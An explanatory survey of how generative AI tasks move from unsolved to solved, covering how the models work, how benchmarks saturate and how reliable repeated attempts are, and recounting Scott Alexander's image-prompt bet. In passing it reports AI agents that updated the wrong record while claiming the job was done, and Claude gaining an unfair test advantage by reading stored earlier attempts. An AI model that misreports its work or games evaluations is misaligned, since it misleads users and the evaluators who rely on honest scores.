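# Which generative AI tasks have gone from unsolved to solved, and how far public understanding lags

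## Generative models and the lists of things they could not do

A generative model is a computer system that learns from many examples to produce new text, images, sound, video or code, usually in response to a prompt, which is an instruction or description that a user types in. Since 2022, such models have become able to do many things that researchers and critics had said, or tests had shown, they could not do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment guided by over 100 experts, illustrates the change with images that four generators, each among the best of its time, produced from the same prompt. The prompt asks for a person presenting in a university lab meeting room, with a diagram of mitosis (the division of one cell into two) on a large screen behind them. The generators are OpenAI's DALL-E 2 (March 2022), DALL-E 3 (October 2023)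 and GPT-4o (May 2024), and Google's Nano Banana Pro (November 2025).

Bengio and colleagues point to a steep rise in realism over less than four years. Their prompt also sets a harder task, which is to draw the stages of cell division in order and spell any labels correctly. An image can show a realistic lecturer and room and still get the diagram wrong. Fortune's *OpenAI releases new image model* (2025) credits Nano Banana Pro with diagrams that made sense and with clean lettering, which had been a problem for image models for years. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, has a similar series covering eight versions of the image generator Midjourney, from February 2022 to April 2025. Its prompt asks only for a hyper-realistic image of Harry Potter, so it tests little beyond likeness and finish. Both series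 make the progress easy to see, but they show only one picture per model and don't report how often each model gets the picture right.

### How the generators work

Nearly all of these systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple computing units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. During training, the network makes a prediction about an example, and an algorithm measures the error, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The long first stage of training a leading general-purpose model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. The two main kinds of generator differ in what the network learns to predict.

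A diffusion model learns to predict noise. Training starts with a real image, x₀, and a program mixes random noise, ε, into it:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

The number aₜ sets the mixture of image and noise, from an almost intact image when aₜ is near 1 to almost pure noise when it is near 0. The network receives the noisy image xₜ, the noise level, and an encoding of the image's caption (a set of numbers that a separate text network computes from the words). From these it estimates the added noise ε, and training reduces the squared difference between the estimate and ε.

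Generation runs the process backwards. The program starts from pure noise, the network estimates the noise in it, the program removes part of that estimate, and the cycle repeats, often some tens of times, until a clean picture is left. The broad layout settles in the early steps and the fine detail in the late ones. To make the picture follow the prompt closely, many systems run the network twice at each step, once with the encoded prompt and once without, and exaggerate the difference:

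noise to remove = n₀ + w · (n₁ − n₀)

Here n₁ is the estimate with the prompt, n₀ is the estimate without it, and w is a number above 1. The network receives only an encoding of the prompt's words. If the encoding does not clearly record which adjective belongs to which noun, the later steps cannot recover that information.

Next-token prediction works on a sequence. A program cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network learns to assign a probability to every possible next token, given all the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text is then a product:

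P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The system writes by drawing one token from the distribution, adding it to the sequence, and repeating. The same method works for images once another network has divided them into patches and replaced each patch with an entry from a fixed dictionary of visual pieces. The model then produces the entries one after another, and a decoder turns them into a picture. DALL-E 2 is a diffusion model, whereas the image generator that OpenAI built into GPT-4o works by next-token prediction. Outsiders often cannot tell which method, or which blend of the two, a newer product uses. According to Stanford HAI, the most capable recent models are among the least transparent.

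A language model can also write out intermediate steps before its answer, and since late 2024 developers have trained models specifically to do this. Bengio and colleagues show the effect with a riddle about a thing that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until someone grinds it, and stays dry until someone drowns it. A model that skipped the intermediate steps answered "sugar cube" and justified it fluently. When a model used them, it checked a pencil, a candle and a coffee bean against each line and settled on the coffee bean. OpenAI's Images 2.0 also goes through a reasoning stage before it makes a picture, according to the headline of TNW's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*.

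Both methods involve chance. Diffusion starts from random noise, and next-token generation draws each token from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can give a good result on one attempt and a bad one on the next. Each output is only a sample of what a model does, which complicates nearly every claim about what a model can or cannot do.

A model is multimodal if it takes in or produces more than one kind of data. GPT-5, for example, processes text, images and audio. Bengio and colleagues distinguish such a model from the product around it, such as ChatGPT, a system that joins several models to a chat window, web access and other software. The difference affects what a test measures. In 2023 ChatGPT produced pictures by writing a description and passing it to DALL-E 3, which received nothing that the description left out. A single network that both takes in and generates images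 can work from the user's own picture. When ChatGPT solves a problem by running code, the result shows what the system can do, and the model on its own might have failed.

### Models and their use, 2022 to 2026

The table lists the main releases that later sections refer to. Companies often show a model months before they open it to the public, so some dates depend on whether one counts the first showing or the public release. GPT-4o, for example, dates from May 2024, but ChatGPT users got its image generator only in early 2025.

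| Year | Images | Video | Language and multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Midjourney V1 (February), DALL-E 2 (March), Stable Diffusion (August) | Research demonstrations | ChatGPT (November) |
| 2023 | Midjourney V5 (March), DALL-E 3 (October) | Early tools from Runway and Pika | GPT-4 (March) |
| 2024 | Midjourney V6.1 (July) | Sora (shown in February, on sale in December) | GPT-4o (May), o1 (September) |
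| 2025 | GPT-4o's image generator (March), Nano Banana (August), Nano Banana Pro (November), gpt-image-1.5 (December) | Veo 3 (May), Sora 2 (September) | DeepSeek-R1 (January), Gemini 2.5 Pro (March), GPT-5 (August), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September) |
| 2026 | Nano Banana 2 (February), ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April), 2.5 (September), 2.6 (November) | Seedance 2.0, Gemini Omni Flash (May) | Claude Opus 4.6 (by March), GPT-6 Astra (around 1 September) |

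Releases have become more frequent. DALL-E 3 came nineteen months after DALL-E 2. Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2* dates gpt-image-1.5 to December 2025, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0, Codex Labs developer training service* (2026) dates its successor, ChatGPT Images 2.0, to 21 April. Images 2.5 came out on 8 September, which was a week after GPT-6 Astra according to 9to5Mac, and Images 2.6 followed eight weeks later. Google kept a similar pace. Raisinghani (2026), in *Nano Banana 2*, lists three image models between August 2025 and February 2026. Google first showed Gemini Omni Flash on 19 May 2026, and the model had taken first place for video generation on a public ranking by the time *Google pairs Nano Banana update with video API* was published. A statement about what "AI image generators" cannot do should therefore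 specify the month and preferably the model.

Use has grown as the models have improved. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people create 4 billion images a week with its tools, or about 6,600 every second. Eight weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reported more than 3 billion. The later count, from November, also names the coding product Codex, so some of the rise may come from wider counting. For AI of all kinds, Bengio and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that at least 700 million people used leading systems every week. Stanford HAI put adoption of generative AI at nearly 53% of the population within three years. These two figures measure different things, since 700 million is less than a tenth of the world's population.

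### Where the lists come from

People who say AI cannot do something usually draw, knowingly or not, on one of four sources: a researcher's challenge problem, a critic's counterexample, a benchmark, or a public bet or quiz. These sources differ in how tasks are chosen and in which person or rule decides when a task counts as solved.

To pose a challenge problem, a researcher picks a task and explains why success would take some ability that machines lack, as the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy did in 2012 with a single funny photograph. The explanation is the valuable part, because it lets us know what we would learn from a solution. Challenge problems tend to lack a set standard for success, so one is considered solved when the researcher who posed it concedes or when the field gradually comes to agree that it has been solved.

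Lists that experts draw up together have the same problem. In late 2025, Bengio and colleagues listed tasks that most experts agreed general-purpose AI could not perform. These included completing projects of several days on its own, writing text free of false statements "with very high reliability", doing useful housework through a robot, solving mathematics and science problems that require novel insight, and working as well in languages with little digital presence as in English. The entry on mathematics was out of date within a year. The entry on false statements could remain on the list indefinitely, because "very high" is not defined by a number.

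Critics' counterexamples take less work to produce. Someone types a prompt, gets a hand with six fingers or a garbled street sign, and posts the result. Such examples have often exposed weaknesses that average scores hide, but one bad output proves only that the failure rate is above zero. If one image in a thousand had a gross fault, OpenAI's November volume would still include 4 million faulty images a week, so examples would be easy to find. Nobody has the authority to declare such an item solved. A defender reruns the prompt and posts a success, the critic changes a word and posts a new failure, and both may be reporting honestly. A famous prompt also loses its value as a test, because developers can train their models to handle it.

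Counterexamples are more informative when researchers vary them systematically, because the results then provide evidence about a whole class of questions. Bengio and colleagues cite such work on mathematics problems, in which adding a piece of irrelevant information could significantly lower a model's accuracy.

A benchmark fixes a set of tasks and a scoring rule before anyone runs the models. A careful one takes a lot of work to make. For FrontierMath, mathematicians wrote original problems, more than 60 mathematicians vetted them, and the makers kept the set unpublished so that models could not be trained on it. Bengio and colleagues report that about a quarter of the problems are at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, half need graduate knowledge, and the hardest quarter can take a leading mathematician hours or days. When the benchmark was introduced in 2024, the best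 systems scored under 2%. GPT-5 reached about 25% the following year.

The scoring rule determines whether each answer is correct, but not what total score counts as solving the task. A common convention is to compare the score with people's. Stanford HAI express the year's best score as a percentage of a human baseline, so 105% means a result 5% better than the human one. The baseline can be modest, as on Video-MMMU, a set of questions about educational videos, where it is 74.4% and a model could match it while missing a quarter of the questions. A task is also often treated as solved when its test is saturated, meaning that the top models all score too high for the test to separate them, and researchers move on to a harder one. Models can reach either point too early if test questions have leaked into their training data. This is called contamination, and according to Bengio and colleagues,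 most developers neither track nor disclose it. Faulty questions also distort scores. Stanford HAI describe a statistical screen that picks out suspicious questions for experts to check, and in the best case, 84% of the questions it flagged were invalid.

Testers use votes to judge qualities that have no answer key, such as whether a picture looks good. On the Arena, a public website, people compare two outputs for the same prompt and choose one without knowing which model made which. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which only the gap between two players matters. *Google pairs Nano Banana update with video API* reports that in the 2026 video editing rankings, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 stood at 1,377 and Gemini Omni Flash at 1,347. Under the usual Elo formula, a 30-point gap means the leader wins about 54 votes in 100. Because the ratings only compare models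 with each other, no score shows that a task is solved. A model can top the table while failing at the task most of the time, as long as its rivals fail more often.

Bets define most explicitly when a task counts as solved, because two people who disagree have to write down the task, the deadline, the number of attempts and the judge's name before they bet. The blogger Scott Alexander made such a bet in 2022 about whether image models would learn to follow detailed descriptions. The terms bind only the two parties, so onlookers who think the judge too lenient can still consider the task unsolved. In a quiz, whoever writes the answer key decides. The research institute Ai2, for example, has asked members of the public which tasks AI can do. An answer key is correct when someone writes it, but then goes out of date with nothing to alert the reader. One that listed clean lettering among the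 things image models could not do would have needed correcting by the end of November 2025.

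## What it takes to call a capability solved

Two people can agree on everything a model has done and still disagree about whether it "can" do the task, because the word leaves open how often the model must succeed and on which inputs. Most uses of "solved" come down to one of five standards. From the weakest to the strictest, they are:

1. Shown once: at least one output is correct.
2. Passes a published test: the model reaches a set score on a fixed benchmark.
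3. Reliable on each attempt: a single try nearly always succeeds, with nobody picking the best of several.
4. Holds on new variants: the success rate stays high on versions of the task that nobody has published.
5. Usable without checking: errors are so rare, or so cheap, that people can act on the output without inspecting it.

In March 2026, reading an analogue clock met only the weakest of these standards. Models had read many clocks correctly, but Stanford HAI reports that the best model was right about half the time on ClockBench, a set of 720 questions about 180 clock designs. People were right about 90% of the time.

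A model can do well on a test of routine office work and still be unreliable. For *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), Li, Ko and colleagues wrote 507 tasks, such as refunding part of an order or changing a booking. In each task, an AI agent (a model that takes actions through software tools) talks with a simulated customer and works in a mock company database. A program then checks that the agent made the right changes and no others. The researchers ran each model 20 times on every task. Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, completed 89% of the tasks at least once, so it would do well on a test that counted the best of 20 attempts. But only 52% of its attempts succeeded, and it completed just 11% of the tasks all 20 times.

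A model's reliability on planning puzzles can depend on familiar wording. In results that Stanford HAI reproduces, GPT-5 solved all 45 Spanner puzzles, which involve collecting tools to tighten nuts. When the testers scrambled the descriptions to disguise their structure, it solved 38. On block-stacking puzzles, its score fell from 21 to 12. LAMA, a conventional planning program that searches through the possible states, scored the same on both versions, so the puzzles had not become harder.

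AI's performance in competition mathematics held up on new problems as early as 2025. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets new problems every year, and Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 of 42 points that year, enough for a gold medal. The seven points it lost equal the value of one of the six problems. It wrote its solutions in ordinary language, so a reader who couldn't follow the mathematics would not have known which one to distrust.

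Whether people can skip checking depends on the use as well as the model. As a rough rule, they can skip it when the probability of an error, multiplied by the harm it would do, is less than the effort of checking. The same rate of misspelling can be fine on a party invitation and unacceptable on a medicine label. Errors also do more harm when they look like successes. Li and colleagues found that many failed attempts ended cleanly after valid changes to the database. In some of them, the agent had updated the wrong record and reported that the job was done, so the customer had no reason to check.

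### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Let p be the per-attempt reliability, meaning the probability that a single attempt is correct. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. This gives two very different measures of success:

best-of-k success (at least one correct) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

success on all k attempts = pᵏ

If a model has a 20% chance of success on each attempt (p = 0.2) and makes ten attempts (k = 10), the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Requiring every attempt to succeed is demanding even for a much better model. An agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time, according to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing from Anthropic, the developer of Claude.

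The right measure of success depends on whether someone can pick out the good attempts. An illustrator who generates ten pictures and keeps one needs only one of them to be good. A customer who asks an automated help desk for a refund gets a single attempt. Scott Alexander's 2022 bet on image models used a best-of-ten rule, so a win under its terms would show little about how often a single attempt succeeds.

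Long prompts reduce p quickly. If a prompt has n independent details, and the model gets each one right with probability q, it gets all of them right with probability p = qⁿ. For q = 0.95 and n = 20, that is about 36%. To get the whole picture right 95% of the time, it would have to get each detail right about 99.7% of the time. But under a best-of-ten rule, a model at 36% would still pass nearly 99% of the time, because it needs only one perfect picture in ten.

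These formulas assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, but that chance differs a lot between real tasks. In Li and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5 had the highest average, succeeding on 66.5% of attempts. If that had been its chance on every task, it would have completed only about 0.03% of them on all 20 attempts (0.665²⁰), but it completed 47.5%. The average combines tasks that the model does almost without fail and tasks that it often or always gets wrong. It is therefore more accurate to say that Opus 5 has solved about half of these tasks than to say that this kind of work is two-thirds solved. It can also be hard to guess which half. The older Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 69% of attempts at retail tasks but only 8% at car insurance tasks.

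A short run of successes can't rule out a high failure rate. If the true failure rate is f, the probability of ten successes in a row is (1 − f)¹⁰, which is 5% when f is about 26%. Ten successes out of ten are therefore consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 26%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback) describes a shortcut for longer runs, the rule of three, which puts the upper limit on the failure rate at roughly 3/n after n trials without a failure. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% thus takes about 300 attempts without a failure. Even if Opus 5 completed a task 20 times out of 20, its failure rate on that task could be about one in seven.

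Published scores are often based on far fewer repeats. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), many papers report only the single-attempt success rate, too often from one run, and rarely state how many runs they used. On the coding tasks in *SWE Atlas* (2026), models' scores fell by a factor of two to three when they had to succeed on all three attempts instead of at least one.

Testers who have recorded N attempts at a task, c of them successful, can estimate best-of-k success without running any more. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the standard formula, which is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one success:

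estimated best-of-k success = 1 − (groups of k from the N − c failures) ÷ (groups of k from all N attempts)

According to the paper, best-of-k success describes repeated sampling from the present model, so an occasional success neither predicts nor limits what the model will achieve after more training.

### Passing a test without the capability

Contamination lets a model recall an answer it could not have worked out. A developer can also raise a score without copying test items, by training the model on many practice items in the test's format. The model then gets better at the subject, the format or both, and the score doesn't show which. Stanford HAI reports that in 2025 critics accused Meta of using special variants of its Llama 4 model to climb a public ranking, and of possibly training on test data. Meta disputed this.

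Keeping test questions secret protects against models copying the answers, but it may do less against practice on similar questions. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared 60 benchmarks for language models and found that those with hidden questions had lost about as much of their ability to distinguish the top models as the public ones had. Only four of the 60 were private, so this is weak evidence that secrecy fails.

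Lenient grading inflates scores, just as leaked answers do. A grader that read only the agent's final message would have passed many of the failures that Li and colleagues caught by inspecting the database. Sometimes the test environment itself contains information that helps the agent. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic found that Claude had gained an unfair advantage by looking through the stored history of earlier attempts.

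Testers can guard against all this by varying the items, as with the scrambled puzzles. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue that this matters less as models improve. Across several models and datasets, they found that the better a model did at a task, the more consistent it was across different wordings of the same question. They conclude that models are already reliable on older, easier tasks. If they are right, a very high score on such a task is fair evidence that the ability will hold on new variants. But their variations, such as paraphrases and different sampling settings, were milder than disguising a problem's structure. GPT-5 lost its perfect score on Spanner when the problems were disguised in that way.

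### Failing a test despite having the capability

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published scientific papers from the code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% with the benchmark project's own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work, according to Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. With Anthropic's Claude Code as the scaffold, the same model scored 78% on the leaderboard, for about half the cost. Anthropic reports that the score rose to 95% after corrections to the grading. The old grader had rejected "96.12" because the reference answer was "96.124991…", and some tasks involved randomness that made an exact match impossible.

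The benchmark's makers announced the result in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a week after they published the low score. The model had not changed. Its score rose by 53 points, about 36 from the change in scaffold and the rest from changes in grading. "Solved" here means that a model passed the published test. The score does not show how often the model would reproduce the same paper on repeated attempts, or how it would do on papers outside the set.

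Mistakes of this sort are common enough that Anthropic treats a very low score as a reason to inspect the test. Its guide advises that, with current models, a task that fails on all of a hundred attempts is more likely to be broken than too hard. Opus 4.5 was marked as failing one flight-booking test because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. Computing resources can also affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a coding test, between the set-ups with the most and the fewest resources, which is often larger than the gap between top models. SWE-bench Verified, once the leading test of software repair, was retired partly because its graders rejected correct code.

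Faulty questions lower scores too. Stanford HAI reports that the share of invalid questions ranges from 2% on a set of mathematics questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, to 42% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The accompanying chart labels these numbers as precision at 50, which normally means the share of real faults among the 50 questions that a screening method ranks as most suspicious. If so, the 42% applies only to those 50 GSM8K questions, and the share for the whole test is probably much lower.

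In everyday arguments, a weak prompt or an old model can easily produce the same false negative. Stanford HAI put the effect of prompt wording on MMLU scores at about 4% to 5%. The model's age can matter far more. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions across dozens of academic subjects, rose from under 10% to 38.3% within a year. Anyone who last tried such questions in 2024 would have had a badly outdated view of what models could do by the end of 2025.

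### Tests that wear out

Stanford HAI concludes that tests designed to stay difficult for years now saturate in months. Its main example, Humanity's Last Exam, shows the speed of the change but had not yet saturated, with a score of 38.3%. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, is a clearer case. The best models reached 93% in 2025, compared with 81.2% for human experts. *RIP classic benchmarks*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes GPQA as clearly saturated.

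Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the top models' scores are too close to separate but not yet near the highest score that the test allows. On a stagnated test, a better kind of model may pull away from the rest later. To measure how tightly the leaders are bunched, they take the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, divide it by the statistical uncertainty of that gap to get R, and compute

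saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more. The tasks they test are not necessarily solved, because the formula treats the best score so far as the ceiling. On a 400-question test, five models scoring from 91% to 93% give an index of about 0.95, and so do five models scoring from 10% to 12%. Akhtar and colleagues say that a saturated test means a solved task only if the test was valid.

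The tests that saturate are also usually text-only questions that are easy to grade, take little time and favour human experts, according to Epoch AI. It suggests dropping one of these features to find tasks that are still hard. Ordinary use often differs from these tests. Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, sorted what people do with language models into six groups, including summarising and reviewing their own work, but found suitable benchmarks for only four.

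### Translation and chest X-rays

In 2018, Microsoft researchers wrote that their system for translating Chinese news into English was "at human parity when compared to professional human translations". Bilingual raters had scored its sentences about as highly as a professional's. In *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, Sharoff (2026) considers the claim flawed at the time because the experimental set-up was unsuitable. The raters had judged sentences one by one, which hides faults such as a name that changes from one sentence to the next. When other researchers showed professional translators whole documents, they preferred the human versions.

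Microsoft's system had passed a published test whose grading method missed an important class of errors. The phrase "human parity" suggested something closer to a system that could replace a translator. Parity is also easy to claim from an insensitive test, because a study that finds no difference between two translations may have been unable to detect one.

Sharoff adds that the claim looks much more reasonable in 2025, and warns that critics who focus on the faults of current systems, or on examples chosen to make those systems fail, can miss steady improvement. This seems a fair judgement, but Sharoff gives no new measurement to support it. For others to check the claim, it would have to specify the languages, the kind of text and whether the raters saw whole documents.

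Ai2's quiz asked whether AI can analyse chest X-rays at least as accurately as a radiologist. *U.S. Adults Fail AI 101*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the company's founder, the computer scientist Andrew Ng, leaned towards answering "don't know". He had contributed to research on a system that performed about as well as radiologists, which supported answering "true", but systems that beat people in a laboratory often aren't robust enough to beat them elsewhere.

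That was a sensible response, because the question didn't include a standard. A system might match radiologists on a fixed set of images and then do worse at another hospital with different scanners and patients. It might do well there too and still make errors serious enough that no hospital would act on its readings without review. Each of these standards can be tested, and the results may differ. A true-or-false quiz has to be scored by one of them, but the people taking it aren't told which.

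### The human baseline

One objection to the stricter standards is that no human skill would meet them. On ClockBench, people misread about one clock in ten. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, they fail more than a quarter of the time. Newspapers employ editors and hospitals arrange second opinions because skilled people make mistakes. If we say that a person who succeeds 90% of the time can do a task, it seems arbitrary to require 99.9% from a model before saying the same.

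The objection is right that perfection is the wrong requirement. But before anyone can say that a model has caught up with people, somebody has to measure how well people do on the same items with the same grading. Akhtar and colleagues left human scores out of their definition of saturation partly because such scores are often missing or inconsistently measured. Testing conditions also matter a great deal. On LongBench v2, which tests the understanding of long documents, human experts scored 53.7% and the best model 57.7%, but the experts had only 15 minutes. The result doesn't show how the model would compare with experts who had more time.

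A useful baseline also records how bad the mistakes are. When people misread a clock on ClockBench, their median error was three minutes, while the models' median errors ranged from about one to three hours. Even if a model misread clocks no more often than people do, errors that large would still make it less useful for telling the time.

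## Images that match every detail of a description

Image generators could draw convincing objects well before they could arrange them as the user asked. In 2022, DALL-E 2 could draw an astronaut, a fox and lipstick, but when asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. This is a failure of attribute binding, the ability to attach each property to the right object. Binding is one part of compositionality, the ability to combine objects, properties and relations as described.

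Surge AI, a company whose workers rate the output of AI models, gave DALL-E 2 another prompt of this kind, describing a blue dog beside a purple lake, with a red cat sitting on the dog and a black pig flying overhead. None of the pictures had a blue dog or a flying pig. Only one of the cats was red, and in two pictures the cat was sitting on the pig.

### Where the details got lost

Surge compared DALL-E 2 to a "bag-of-words model", a program that records which words a text contains but not how they fit together. Suppose such a program gives each word a list of numbers, v, and encodes a prompt as the sum of those lists. Then

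v(brown) + v(dog) + v(black) + v(cat) = v(black) + v(dog) + v(brown) + v(cat)

so "a brown dog and a black cat" and "a black dog and a brown cat" have exactly the same encoding. An image network that receives this encoding can't know which animal should be brown. It will tend to produce whichever arrangement was more common in its training pictures, and in those pictures lipstick is nearly always on people.

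DALL-E 2's encoder was more sophisticated than a sum, but its training had a similar effect. It came from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. Relations between words rarely matter for that task. If a picture shows an astronaut, a fox and lipstick, and only one caption in a large batch mentions all three, that caption is almost certainly the right one, regardless of who is wearing the lipstick. CLIP also reads at most 77 tokens. Kamath, Chang and colleagues note in *GenEval 2* (2025) that several later models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, still used CLIP and so cut off the ends of long prompts.

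A better encoding doesn't guarantee a better picture, because the image network also has to use it correctly. Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts* that none of the usual designs explicitly represents a requirement such as "exactly four objects". The network turns text into pixels through a smooth learned mapping, which suits an overall colour scheme better than an exact number.

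Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026), in *NegT2IBench*, tested how the old image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 handles negation with its usual encoder and with one trained to distinguish phrases such as "red" and "not red". The share of correct images rose only from 14.5% to 14.9%. The two runs also differed in how strongly the prompt steered the image, so the comparison doesn't isolate the encoder's effect, but it gives no sign that a new encoder is enough to make the model handle negation reliably.

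### How developers improved binding

Some developers replaced or supplemented CLIP with a language model. Google's Imagen (2022) encoded prompts with a model trained on text alone. Such a model learns to predict missing words, and to do that well it has to keep track of which adjective goes with which noun.

Training on better captions also helped. Captions on the web usually name the main subject and leave out most of what is visible, so a network trained on them learns little about positions and relations. OpenAI trained DALL-E 3 mostly on long, detailed captions written by another model. DALL-E 3 followed prompts much more closely than DALL-E 2. But in *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that it still performed well below people, especially on scenes with more than five objects and several relations.

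A more radical change was to generate the image inside the language model itself, as GPT-4o does. The same network processes the prompt and produces the picture, so there is no separate encoder to lose information. It can also draw on the earlier conversation. OpenAI reported in *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) that the model could handle 10 to 20 different objects, whereas other systems struggled with about five to eight. The company attributed this to a "tighter binding of objects to their traits and relations".

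The newest remedy is to plan the picture in words before drawing it. ChatGPT Images 2.0 has a Thinking mode that can search the web and plan a layout first, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Images 2.0, Bringing Reasoning to AI Image Creation* (2026). A separate language model can do some of this planning by rewriting the user's prompt. Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026), in *GenOlympiad*, tested this on deliberately hard prompts with GPT-Image-2.5, the model behind ChatGPT Images 2.5. When the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts, the share of images that met every requirement rose from 14.9% to 33.0%. A smaller rewriting model, PromptEnhancer-32B, made almost no difference.

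The score improved most, from 6.5% to 55.8%, on tasks that required working something out from the prompt, such as which numbers 23 dice should show to add up to 131. A language model can do the sum and list the dice, so the image model only has to draw them. On tasks about perspective and three-dimensional shape, the score fell from 18.4% to 12.5%, perhaps because a longer description doesn't help the image model draw the shape.

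### The bet on five prompts

Scott Alexander's bet, which began in June 2022, is the best-known record of this progress. Alexander had written on his blog that a slightly better language model would probably fix most of DALL-E 2's errors. A commenter called Vitor disagreed, arguing that such prompts required an internal model of the world, and wrote that truly solving the problem "seems AI-complete to me", meaning about as hard as building human-level AI. They bet $100 on five prompts, which asked for:

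1. in stained glass, a woman in a library, and on her shoulder a raven that has a key in its mouth
2. in oils, a man in a factory who is looking at a cat in a top hat
3. as digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
4. as a 3D render, an astronaut in space who is holding a fox with lipstick on
5. as pixel art, a farmer who is holding a red basketball in a cathedral

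On 1 June 2025, they would give each prompt to the best image model available and generate ten images. A prompt passed if at least one of its ten images was correct in every detail, and Alexander needed three of the five prompts to pass. The images could show robots instead of people, because some models at the time refused to draw humans. If the two disagreed, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would decide. The table follows Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, the post in which Alexander announced the result.

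| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Score | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | None | 0/5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Cat | 1/5 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Cat, farmer | 2/5 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | Midjourney | None | 0/5 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Cat, llama, farmer | 3/5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | All five | 5/5 | Alexander, with Gwern's agreement |

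Readers disputed the score for September 2022. Alexander had looked at Imagen's pictures and announced that he had won the three-year bet in three months, with the cat, the llama and the basketball. Surge AI then asked ten of its raters to judge the pictures. Nine accepted the best cat picture, five accepted a llama with a globe-like object near its tail, and none thought any of the robots looked like a farmer.

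Surge also asked raters to guess the prompts from the pictures. Nobody who saw the fox mentioned lipstick, and nobody thought the bell was on the llama's tail. People reported a cane, an umbrella or a doughnut instead of the raven's key. This is a useful check because people who already know the prompt can easily see details that aren't there.

In January 2024, five raters judged ten images per prompt from DALL-E 3 and ten from Midjourney. Surge AI reports that nine of DALL-E 3's cat pictures were correct, but only two of its farmer pictures were. The other eight failed mostly because the basketballs looked orange. Both prompts still counted as passes in the bet. DALL-E 3 got none of the llama, raven or fox pictures right, although two of the fox pictures came close. In one, the fox wore lipstick but floated in front of the astronaut. All 50 of Midjourney's pictures failed.

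By his own count, Alexander reached three out of five in December 2024, when a reader posted pictures from Imagen 3. He had tried to contact Surge's founder, Edwin Chen, for an independent verdict but got no reply, so he let the bet run to its end. On 1 June 2025, GPT-4o produced correct pictures for all five prompts on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and accepted the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Five first-try successes are much better than the bet required, but they are still consistent with a success rate as low as about 55% per attempt.

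OpenAI released the winning model, GPT-4o's image generator, on 25 March 2025, not in May 2025, the date given in Alexander's post. The correction doesn't change who won, but it means the model was available more than two months before the deadline.

### Does winning the bet mean mastery?

Alexander's post opens by describing the bet as one on whether AI would "master image compositionality". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, accepts that Alexander won but rejects that description. His argument has three premises:

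1. The prompts had been public for three years. They could have entered the training data, and a developer can create extra training examples to fix any known failure.
2. Success on some prompts doesn't imply a general ability. To infer mastery from five successes is to assume that what is true of a part is true of the whole.
3. The same model still fails on other prompts that depend on compositionality, and such prompts are easy to find.

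To support the third premise, Marcus asked GPT-4o for a row of five characters on a stage: a person with one arm, a dog with five legs, a bear with three heads, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor holding a bicycle with no wheels. The model failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads, and the bicycle had one wheel. When Marcus asked the model to check its picture, it described its errors incorrectly.

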